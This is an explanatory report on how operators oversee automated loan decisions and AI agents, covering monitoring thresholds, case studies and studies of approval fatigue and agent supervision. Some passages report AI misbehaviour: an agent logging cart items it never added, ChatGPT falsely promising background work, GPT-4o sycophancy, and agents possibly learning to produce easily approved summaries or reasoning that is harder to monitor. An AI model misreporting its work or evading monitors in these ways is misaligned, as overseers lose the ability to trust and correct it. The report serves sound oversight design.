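The lender can also monitor the alerts and how officers respond to them. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends that healthcare organisations track indicators including alert volume, override rate and response time. If officers used to spend a minute on each note and now dismiss it within two seconds, they have probably stopped reading. A high override rate is harder to interpret, because the alerts may be wrong or the officers careless. Someone should review a sample of dismissed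 notes to find out which.

Before removing its noisiest checks, the lender should find out what else would catch the same faults. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* similarly recommends verifying the fallback before switching off an automated judge that blocks unsafe outputs or routes urgent cases. The lender can often keep a noisy check by sending its results to the team leader in a weekly list instead of interrupting the officers.

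### Relying on the monitor

A monitor with few false alarms creates a different risk. Officers who see a green light on the dashboard every morning may conclude that somebody has already checked the files. They then make omission errors, missing problems that the monitor does not flag, as participants in the life-support experiment did when the diagnostic aid gave no alert.

The wording on the screen can reduce this risk. "All systems normal" suggests that the decisions are right, whereas a longer message such as "All income fields are filled; nobody has compared them with the payslips" shows the officer what she still has to do. The lender should also explain in training which faults the charts cannot detect, using an example such as the foreign pensions. Some of the planted faults should be ones that trigger no alert.

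A lack of alerts may also mean that the monitor has stopped working. At the Mayo Clinic, a weekly email lists the number of runs for every algorithm whether or not anything is wrong, so people would notice if it didn't arrive. The lender could go further and test its monitors once a month. An analyst would use a copy of the system to replay a past week of applications with a known fault, such as an approval rate of 56 per cent, and check that the right person received an alert.

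A monitor that reads the same data as the system can repeat the system's mistakes. When the freelancers were wrongly refused, software that relied on the system's records would have adjusted for the apparent change in mix and reported no problem. At least one regular check should therefore start from the original documents, and the daily audit of 20 files is a convenient place for it.

### Turning operators' reports into automated checks

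Once an officer has found the fault with foreign pensions, she should not have to catch every later case herself. After she reports the first case, an analyst can search all applications since the form changed for files that contain a pension statement but show no income. After ten working days there should be about 20 such files. The analyst then adds the same condition to the software as an input check, which holds these files before the system decides.

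Before the check goes live, the analyst should run it on the 24,000 baseline applications. If it flags three of them without good reason, officers can expect one false note every 20 working days, which is acceptable. If it flags 600, or ten a day, the condition is too broad and should be narrowed. The analyst should also record who asked for the check and when somebody will review it, because a check written for one form serves no purpose once that form is replaced.

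AI companies have also added automated checks after incidents. OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its own, and decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users, because the routing error had appeared only there. After the Claude Code problems, Anthropic reran its automated code reviewer on the faulty update. With a newer model and access to all the relevant code, the reviewer found the fault that it and the human reviewers had missed.

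Software can also search for problems that nobody has yet described. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had AI models search ChatGPT conversations for users who became more upset or frustrated, then check whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one case, ChatGPT had repeatedly promised to work in the background, which it could not do, while the user waited for hours. More capable models found more of the real problems and raised fewer false alarms. The lender could search complaints and the comments officers write when they override a decision in the same way, but this would miss a group that never complains.

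All of this depends on operators reporting what they see. Chow and colleagues found that radiologists struggled to get colleagues to record AI errors consistently because it added to their workload. A button beside each decision would help if it automatically attached the file, input values, form version and system version. The analyst could then sort the reports by version or supplier and see whether they began with a particular change, which Anthropic could not easily do in August 2025. At the Mayo Clinic, whoever files a ticket hears when the problem is resolved. The loan officer should get the same message, along with the number of other applicants her report helped.

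## What an operator does after noticing a deviation

The lender needs a written procedure for the minutes after an officer notices a deviation, covering what she must record, whom she must tell and what she may stop in the meantime. It should include thresholds for when a doubtful file justifies holding a group of applications or switching the system off.

### From the first doubt to a report

Suppose an officer sees that the system has refused a paramedic because of low income, although his payslip shows 3,400 a month. Before changing anything, she records the input values, the decision, the stated reason, the versions of the system and the form, and the decision she expected. If she first corrected the income field and ran the application again, she might overwrite the wrong figure, which is the best clue to the cause.

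She compares the case with her one-page range. The system has recorded an annual income of 3,400, far below the tested minimum of 12,000, so this is a deviation. If she had only disagreed with the refusal of a borderline applicant, she would have applied the lender's criteria for such cases. She also checks where the figure came from, in case the paramedic mistyped it himself. Five minutes is a sensible limit for this step. If she still cannot explain the file by then, she treats it as doubtful.

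Next she either overrides the decision, replacing it with her own, or holds it, so that it doesn't take effect until somebody has looked into it. She should override if the problem concerns one applicant and she has the facts to decide. A hold is better if the cause may affect other people or the decision is hard to undo. The lender can withdraw a refusal letter, for example, but it can't easily recover money it has paid out. Here she holds the refusal, because an override would help the paramedic but not the next applicant whose payslip comes from the same company.

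An officer who notices a deviation reports the case to her team leader straight away. The team leader replies the same day and looks for similar files. Forms of intervention, according to Gaube and colleagues, include correcting an output, flagging a case, escalating a decision, halting a process and redesigning the system. The officer can do the first three herself. Halting the system affects everyone's work, so she needs to know in advance when she or her team leader may do it.

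### Thresholds for holding and stopping

The lender might begin with these thresholds and adjust them after a few months.

| What happens | Response | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| One broken hard rule | Hold the file and all other decisions of that type until someone has tested the rule | Any officer |
| Three similar doubtful cases in a day | Hold all applications that share the feature, and decide them by hand | Team leader |
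| Approval rate outside 55–69% for one day | Investigate the same day while the system keeps running | Team leader |
| Approval rate outside the limits two days running, with no explanation | Decide all applications by hand | Team leader |
| Approval rate below 45% or above 79% after at least 200 applications | Stop the system at once | Team leader or deputy |

One broken hard rule is enough because the check behind it has probably stopped running, and more such decisions may follow.

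A full stop is practical only if the lender has a fallback for deciding applications. Suppose an officer takes 15 minutes to make a binding decision by hand. All 400 applications would take 100 hours, or more than six hours for each of the sixteen officers. They could keep this up for a day or two if they did little else. Deciding only the 40 freelancers' applications by hand would take ten hours, which the team could manage, so holding one group is usually better than a full stop. The lender should rehearse both, since officers who always see a recommendation may get slower at deciding without one.

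### Late stops and needless stops

A low threshold stops more faults early but also interrupts more sound work. The officers raise about 20 false flags a day. Suppose these are spread evenly across 100 kinds of doubt, such as "income differs from payslip". Suppose also that the payroll fault affects eight applications a day and that officers recognise three in ten of them. The table shows the effect of setting the threshold at two, three or four similar cases in a day.

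| Similar cases required | Needless holds | Average time until the payroll fault triggers a hold |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Almost two a day | 1.3 days |
| Three | One every nine working days | 2.2 days |
| Four | One every 176 working days | 5.2 days |

Waiting for a fourth case would nearly eliminate needless holds, but it would take three more days, and the fault causes about five wrong refusals a day. A threshold of three cases is a reasonable compromise, though the result depends on how narrowly the lender defines "similar". If the lender sorted doubts into only 20 broad kinds, that threshold would produce about three needless holds every two days.

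A daily threshold of three cases would never catch the fault with foreign pensions, because it affects only two applications a day. The procedure therefore needs an exception for when an officer can show from the documents that the system has misread a field. One such case should be enough for an analyst to search for others the same day.

For a full stop, the lender can compare costs directly. Stopping is worthwhile if

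probability of a real fault × daily loss from the fault > daily cost of stopping

Suppose the 100 hours of manual work cost 4,000. If the income check has failed, the system might approve ten unverified loans of 8,000 each a day, and the lender might lose a quarter of that money, or 20,000 a day. The lender should then stop the system if it thinks the probability of a real fault is above 20 per cent. It will sometimes stop the system needlessly. When the car plant closed and approvals fell to 170 a day, or 42.5 per cent, a lender using the last threshold in the first table would have stopped a system that was working properly. It would then have had to do at most a day of manual work.

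The calculation works badly for wrong refusals, because the lender loses little when it turns away a creditworthy nurse. She suffers most of the harm, so a manager who counts only the lender's money will tolerate these faults for too long. A threshold based on the number of doubtful cases protects her better.

### Knight Capital

The US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012, partly because its staff had no such procedure. The software was conventional, not AI, but the staff faced the same problem. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

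In late July 2012, a technician copied new code to seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the stock exchanges, but missed the eighth. That server still held code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Nobody checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check.

On 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the order router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The SEC calls the emails a potential opportunity to find the fault. That is fair, but their importance is much clearer in hindsight, because a message that an obsolete function is disabled does not sound like an emergency.

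Once the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders for trades that Knight had already completed. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades, and Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute.

Senior staff noticed almost at once that a large position was building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not display limits or raise automated alerts, so anyone watching had to know the limit already. Under the heavy load, the screen also lagged and showed inaccurate figures. Technology staff searched for the cause while the system went on trading. At one point they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and those servers began to malfunction too.

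The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. For the lender, this means stopping the affected decisions first, then looking for the cause in a copy of the system. The lender should also show the limits of 55 and 69 per cent next to the day's approval rate. Before a restart, someone who did not make the repair should test the repaired system on the held files.

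Knight had already received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. According to the SEC, Knight fixed that problem without asking whether its controls would stop other erroneous orders.

The EU's rules for algorithmic trading, in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, cover several of these gaps. Firms must employ enough staff with technical knowledge of their trading algorithms, and their compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work. The trader in charge and an independent risk-control function must monitor trading in real time, with alerts no more than five seconds after the event. Firms also need a "kill" function that can cancel all unexecuted orders at once. These requirements are far more specific than the AI Act's oversight duties. The lender doesn't need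 a five-second limit if it pays out loans the next morning, but its alerts should still arrive before the money leaves.

### Robodebt

Knight's staff had nobody to tell them when to stop. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, some staff recognised the fault and said so, but could not stop it. The scheme raised debts against people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits. It began with pilots in 2015 and continued in various forms for four years. Like Knight's router, it used conventional software.

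The software compared the income people had declared each fortnight with the figures their employers had given the tax office, which often covered a whole year. If the figures differed and the person did not explain why, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period it covered. Suppose a student earned 13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging would give her an income of 500 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, so she could appear to owe money for benefits she was entitled to.

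Compliance officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 such files a year, checking each one, contacting the person and, if necessary, asking the employer for details. The plan for the new scheme was 866,857 reviews covering three financial years, which would have taken about 43 years at the old pace. According to the royal commission's overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the predicted savings depended on removing officers from most of the process. The compliance division's telephone number was deliberately left out of the letters, and managers told officers to direct people to the website.

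Targets made robodebt harder to change. A general manager told the royal commission that senior staff resisted an overhaul because the government's budget targets required more interventions (The New Daily, *Top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul*, 2022). Another staff member testified that his office ranked compliance officers by the calls they made and the debts they raised. He said that when he and his colleagues pointed out invalid assumptions, managers told them that questioning policy was not their job. Several public servants felt silenced after voicing concerns, and some left the public service (Macdonald, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, 2023).

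A lender could create similar pressure on a smaller scale by ranking officers on the number of files they close. An officer who spends ten minutes on a suspicious refusal would then fall behind a colleague who confirms one in ten seconds. The lender should count a properly recorded hold as finished work, even if the suspicion proves unfounded, and its staffing plan should allow time for investigating flags.

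The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended consulting frontline staff when designing new programmes and giving them an open way to provide feedback, which management should review and answer. It also recommended that senior executives spend some time in frontline work. A safeguard will often fail if it depends on staff having the courage to challenge poor practice, and the Australian Public Service Commission observes that this takes particular courage when leaders themselves model the poor practice.

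But better reporting might not have been enough. Lawyers at the responsible department had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and ministers approved the scheme anyway. A report that goes only to the managers responsible for a target may not be passed on, so the lender's officers should also be able to report to someone outside the lending department, such as the compliance officer.

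### Authority without guidance

People who are free to override a system do not necessarily correct its unfair decisions. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a Joint Research Centre experiment on hiring and lending that showed this with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany.

The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. The applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back. The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Those in human resources earned more if the applicant they hired had solved more sums, and those in banking earned more if their borrower had paid back more.

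One group decided without AI. A second received recommendations from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans. A third used a "fair" AI that ignored both characteristics. The researchers told participants which type of AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. Even when an AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. The recommendations still influenced them. Participants who decided without an AI tended to favour women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic one. The generic AI also led participants to discriminate against Italians.

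The overrides did not improve results either. Bankers who decided alone got back an average of 109 units on a loan of 100, about what random choice would have earned. With the generic AI they got 110, although following its recommendations would have earned them 120. With the fair AI they got 107, when following its recommendations would have earned them 115. The AI's advantage may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the researchers did not test the models on separate data.

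A shorter paper by the same team, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, interprets the results as aversion to algorithms, not automation bias. Participants often overrode the fair AI in favour of the kind of applicant they preferred. In interviews, 13 of them said they saw themselves as representing their employer and would not challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

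The experiment was a game with payments of a few euros, and participants chose between two people instead of supervising a stream of decisions. Even so, it is a reason not to simply tell loan officers to use their judgement. The lender should require each override to cite a fact in the file or one of its written criteria, and compare overrides across groups every month. If officers overturn 12 per cent of refusals in one district but only 4 per cent in another, someone should read those files.

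### Operators as scapegoats

A written procedure can also be used against the people who follow it. The EDPS cites Madeleine Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", which protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn of oversight that gives people responsibility for preventing harm but not the means to do it. The law may add to the pressure on operators, since Andrews, in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, expects that if a system causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the instructions.

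This could be unfair. On the lender's figures of four deviations a day and an 80 per cent catch rate, the team will miss about 176 in a working year. Eventually one of these will do serious harm, and the log will show which officer had the file, though she may have been as careful as her colleagues.

One reply is to share responsibility across the layers of oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe, though each task still needs one named person. At the lender, the officer would be responsible for following the procedure on her files, the team leader for responding to reports, and the owner of the expected range for keeping it current.

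Another is to let operators report their own mistakes without penalty. US aviation has done this since the 1970s. Pilots can send confidential safety reports to NASA, and the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The lender could promise not to discipline an officer who reports that she confirmed a wrong refusal. It would then learn about the fault sooner and could still correct the decision. The promise should not cover deliberate breaches or attempts to hide a mistake.

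Before judging whether the officer followed the procedure, the lender should also check whether her screen showed the contradiction, whether her training covered it, and whether she had time to open the file and was allowed to hold it. If her colleagues miss the same kind of error half the time when it is planted as a test, disciplining her would achieve little.

Official investigators have sometimes assigned responsibility beyond the employee closest to the failure. The SEC brought its case against Knight, not the technician who missed a server, and Knight agreed to pay $12 million. After Robodebt, a taskforce found that 12 public servants had breached their code of conduct. According to the broadcaster SBS, they included two former heads of the department that ran the scheme.

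An officer is still at fault if she had the time and authority to check her files but confirmed 25 refusals without opening them. But if the lender gives its officers only 20 seconds a file, it should not record their clicks as human review. It would be more honest to document that most decisions take effect unchecked, and to rely on audits, automatic holds and an easy way for applicants to appeal.

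## Operators of language models and AI agents

The loan-screening system can only approve, refuse or refer, so its expected range consists mostly of numbers. Suppose the lender also introduces an AI agent, a system built on a language model that chooses its own steps and carries them out with software tools. The agent chats with borrowers about late fees and handles 300 conversations a day (the figures are again invented). Its five tools let it read an account, look up the fee rules, send a reply, refund a fee and hand the conversation to a person. The loan officers also supervise the agent, but they can't do so by watching an approval rate.

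### Why the range is harder to state

The lender can count refunds and handovers, but most of the agent's work is writing. If the agent wrongly tells a borrower that a missed payment won't appear on her credit record, the day's totals won't show the error.

Nobody can list every correct sequence of actions for an AI agent. An agent that chooses one of five tools at each of six steps has 15,625 possible sequences (5⁶), not counting differences in the wording of its replies. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, which makes a complete list of actions and failures impossible. Testing many steps also costs far more than testing single answers.

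A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. If ten borrowers ask about the same fee in the same words, the agent might refund nine of them and ask the tenth for proof. Both responses may be acceptable, so an officer who sees the request for proof has not necessarily found a deviation.

Providers also change their models often, and they may change how agents are supervised. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, new sessions of its programming agent on several plans would no longer ask the user to approve each action. An automated check would review the actions instead, unless the user or an administrator had fixed a different setting. Operators therefore have to include the model version and who or what approves the agent's actions when they record its expected range.

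### A range for a refund agent

Limits on what the agent may do replace most of the list of decisions. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a "declared envelope" within which the agent does routine work, while people review high-stakes or irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and rising costs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) divides an agent's authority into the data it may access, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. The distinction between data and inferences matters at the lender because an agent allowed to read a borrower's payment history could infer that she is ill, and the lender may not want it to use that inference.

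| Component | Expected | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The account of the borrower in the conversation, and the fee rules | Opening anyone else's account |
| Tools | The five listed above | Any other tool |
| Refunds | Up to 50 per borrower per month, and 1,200 a day in total | A refund that matches no fee on the account |
| Actions that always need approval | Larger refunds, and refunds to an account that did not pay the fee | Taking one of these actions without approval |
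| Length and cost | 4 to 12 steps, costing up to 0.30 | More than 25 steps, or a cost above 1.00 |
| Refusals | Legal advice, other people's accounts, predictions about loan decisions | Answering such a question, or refusing an ordinary one about a fee |

The lender takes the usual length and cost from a trial period, as it took the approval rate from its baseline. On an average day the agent makes 30 refunds worth a total of 600, so the daily limit is twice the normal total. Refunds deserve the tightest limits because they move money. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the UK's financial regulator worries most about agents that go beyond giving information to start transactions, arrange borrowing or make investments.

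Suppose a borrower wants a late fee of 30 back because her bank's systems were down on the due date. The agent reads her account, checks the rules, refunds the fee and confirms this in a reply, all without an officer. Another borrower asks for three fees of 30 back after the lender's own app failed. The total of 90 is above the limit, so the agent has to ask an officer. The officer should see the fees, the app's fault record and any assumptions the agent has made, such as that all three fees date from the days of the fault.

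Limits on tools and amounts miss some errors. If the agent refunds 30 to a borrower who never paid a late fee, the tool, the amount and the number of steps all look normal. Software can catch this by comparing each refund with the fees on the account. The false statement about the credit record involves no unusual action, so someone has to read the conversation to find it.

The lender also needs a set of fixed test prompts, each with a known right response, to rerun after each update. Suppose it has 40 prompts, and the agent gave the right response to each in about 90 per cent of many earlier runs. After an update, an analyst runs each prompt ten times and investigates any that gets six or fewer right responses. If nothing has changed, about one prompt in 78 will score that low by chance, so the lender can expect a false alarm about every second update. If the agent's rate on a prompt has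 fallen to 50 per cent, this test will detect the drop 83 per cent of the time. Refusals need a stricter rule, because a single run in which the agent reveals another borrower's balance is reason enough to take the agent out of service. The analyst should also rerun the prompts every week, since some updates arrive unannounced.

### How people oversee agents

Most of the evidence comes from programmers, who were the first to use agents on a large scale. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all 17 used agents at work at least weekly.

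The operators began overseeing the agent before it started work. Some listed files it must never delete or agreed a plan with it, and they often broke a job into small pieces they could test separately. They rarely watched the agent at work. A few saw an unusually long run or conversation as a sign of trouble, after which the agent might start doing things nobody had asked for. Correcting an agent midway was unreliable, and one developer described having to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

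Developers talked most about reviewing finished work, and they used four shortcuts to do it. For each shortcut, the table adds what it can miss and what it might look like at the lender.

| Shortcut | What it can miss | Equivalent at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the agent's plan as a record of what it did | Steps that depart from the plan | Reading the agent's summary but not the account |
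| Treating passed tests as proof that the code is right | Faults that no test covers | Assuming that a refund below 50 must be correct |
| Skimming the output and the explanation | Small errors in a long text | Checking only that a reply sounds polite |
| Trusting the agent in an unfamiliar field | Errors that take expertise to recognise | Accepting its account of the insolvency rules |

One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". Another felt more confident when two agents gave similar answers, although two language models can easily make the same mistake.

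Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. That seems fair, but interviews cannot show how many errors the shortcuts let through. The participants also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made it easier to work without live monitoring, and agents now take on longer tasks.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes similar habits in a larger group, based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a later survey of 115. Some set limits in advance, some followed the agent's work as it happened and some reviewed it afterwards. How closely they checked the agent's work depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of an action.

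Usage records from one company's products show how people supervise agents in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

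The reasons for interrupting partly support this. In 32 per cent of cases, people supplied missing technical information or corrected the agent, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. These questions are useful, but an operator cannot rely on them, because an agent that has misunderstood a request may not detect that it needs to ask.

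Long runs are rare but getting longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The lender's range includes an upper limit on steps because an average would hide the runs that most need attention.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other organisations had built on its models. About 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions, seeing each one in isolation. The 0.8 per cent figure is a poor guide for the lender because Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, and by that standard an agent that talks to borrowers routinely takes irreversible actions.

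### What people catch

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a weakness of approving every action, called approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying attention to what they are approving. In August the company reported that Claude Code users approved 97 per cent of requests for single actions. That rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most requests are harmless. But the same users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans. Plans may be easier to judge because they show what the agent is trying to achieve, and people may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

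Anthropic's experiment is more informative. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent on coding tasks, without telling them what the experiment measured. In each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89 per cent).

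Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check stopped alone. The testers refused 15 per cent of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5 per cent of the 116 that it missed. A person who approves actions one by one may therefore be worst at catching the actions that the software misses.

Anthropic sells the product, so it had a reason to want this result. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own files, and the results don't include how many harmless commands the check would have blocked. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant approvals don't work, but points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands got past the check.

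Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. People may choose manual approval for riskier work, which would produce a gap even if both methods were equally safe. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

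Reviewing the whole record afterwards is hard too. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of a web-browsing agent, with 12 people in each. In the first, participants asked it how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, the agent logged that it had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two.

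In the third study, researchers designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with the display, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. They were also more confident with it that the agent was right when they missed an error. Those who accepted wrong answers often said the agent had approached the task reasonably. With only 12 participants, a modest gain in accuracy could easily have gone undetected, but the results give the lender no reason to expect a better screen to solve the problem.

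### Whether agents push people out of the loop

Mitchell and colleagues argue that such failures reinforce one another. An agent produces more plans, commands and explanations than its operator can read, so she begins to approve them out of habit. Because she no longer does the underlying work, she gradually loses the skill to judge it. If the provider then trains the agent on her approvals, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve without careful checking.

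There is good evidence for the beginning of this argument. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, and the developers in the interviews said that they understood code less well when they had not written it. (Passi co-wrote both the interview study and the position paper, so the two are not entirely independent.)

The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. A decline within one session could come from tiredness or habit, and a break might reverse it. The testers may also have kept their skill but come to expect harmless requests, just as people searching for rare targets come to expect no target. Mitchell and colleagues report no experiment of their own and rely on studies of other kinds of automation, developers' accounts of losing concentration, and early findings such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language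 model. None of these sources follows operators of agents over months to see whether their judgement gets worse.

Experienced users interrupt more often, which also fits poorly with the idea that people simply withdraw. This doesn't refute the argument, because nobody checked whether they interrupted at the right moments, and those who keep using an agent for 750 sessions may have been more attentive from the start.

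Mitchell and colleagues present the effect on training as a possible feedback loop, which they have not observed. It is plausible, since OpenAI partly blamed GPT-4o's sycophancy on a training signal based on users' ratings.

The paper answers several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise while it is still working. This difference is real, but users can also adapt by letting the agent run and interrupting it when necessary, which may suit many low-risk tasks. Another objection is that clearer explanations and logs will give people what they need. Mitchell and colleagues reply that explanations can also create unjustified trust, which is consistent with what happened when Grunde-McLaughlin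 and colleagues improved the display.

The paper makes a strong case against asking people to approve everything, and a weaker case that overseeing agents permanently damages their judgement. Most of its remedies are sensible either way. They include limiting what the agent may do alone, grouping related actions into one review, planting errors, taking breaks, and regularly doing the work without the agent. The paper also suggests that operators record their own view before seeing the agent's, but the heart-sound experiment is a reason to test that idea before relying on it.

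### Reviewing actions, watching for exceptions or sampling

The lender has to decide which actions its officers should review. Its 300 daily conversations average seven actions each, or 2,100 actions a day. Approving them all would take nearly six hours at ten seconds each, and almost all would be harmless look-ups. An officer who approved that many look-ups would probably be inattentive by the time a bad refund came up.

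Prior approval is still the only one of the three methods that lets a person stop an error before it takes effect, so the lender should keep it for the few actions where a mistake is costly, such as the five refunds a day that exceed 50. Salerno and colleagues recommend that approval requests make consequences and reversibility clearer, and that people be able to reject a single action without rejecting the whole approach, or reject the approach while allowing the action. An officer might refuse one refund because the fee was correct, or tell the agent to stop refunding fees for a particular reason. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference. An officer who has approved ten large refunds in a row may only be tired, so the software should not start approving them for her.

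With so few requests, planting faults becomes practical. The administrator could add one false request a day, such as a refund of 80 for a fee the borrower never paid, and block the payment whatever the officer decides. Anthropic's experiment used much the same method.

Watching for exceptions takes less time, because software monitors the agent and calls an officer only when the agent leaves its range. Claude Code's automated check, for instance, returns to manual approvals after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. The lender's agent could hand the conversation to an officer after its third blocked action. However, somebody has to set the right limits in advance. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Policies that participants wrote themselves stopped fewer actions that went too far than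 either approving each action or leaving the review to a model did. Before relying on its limits, the lender should test them on invented bad actions chosen by someone other than the person who set the limits.

Exceptions also cannot reveal the false statement about the credit record, since the agent stayed within its limits, but sampling finished conversations can. Sampling is the only one of the three methods that finds kinds of error nobody has thought of, and it gives the lender an error rate to compare from month to month. However, by the time sampling finds an error, the borrower has already received the wrong answer.

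Suppose a fault affects three conversations a day and an officer reads a random 20 of the day's 300 conversations. The officer has a 19 per cent chance of reading an affected conversation on a given day, and a 65 per cent chance over a working week. If the fault concerns refunds, taking ten of the 20 from the 30 conversations with a refund raises the daily chance to 72 per cent. That leaves ten for the other 270 conversations, where the daily chance of finding an equally common fault falls to 11 per cent. The lender might reasonably prefer to read more of these ordinary conversations, because only a reader can spot a mistake in them, whereas the refund limits already cap the damage from a bad refund.

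The officer should compare each reply with the account and the fee rules, not with the agent's own explanation. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) both indicate that AI systems' written reasoning is becoming a less dependable signal. Software can help by listing choices the agent made but did not mention. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether automated monitors can find such choices, including assumptions about incomplete requests and departures from instructions, and point to the evidence for them. At the lender, the software might list the agent's assumption that a borrower's "last payment" meant the one in March.

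Using all three methods is practical if each has a narrow purpose. Five approvals at four minutes each take 20 minutes a day, six exceptions at five minutes each take 30 minutes, and reading 20 conversations takes 100 minutes. The total is two and a half hours, less than half the time needed to approve every action. After a change of model, the lender could double the sample for a week and require approval for every refund until the new model passes the tests with fixed prompts.
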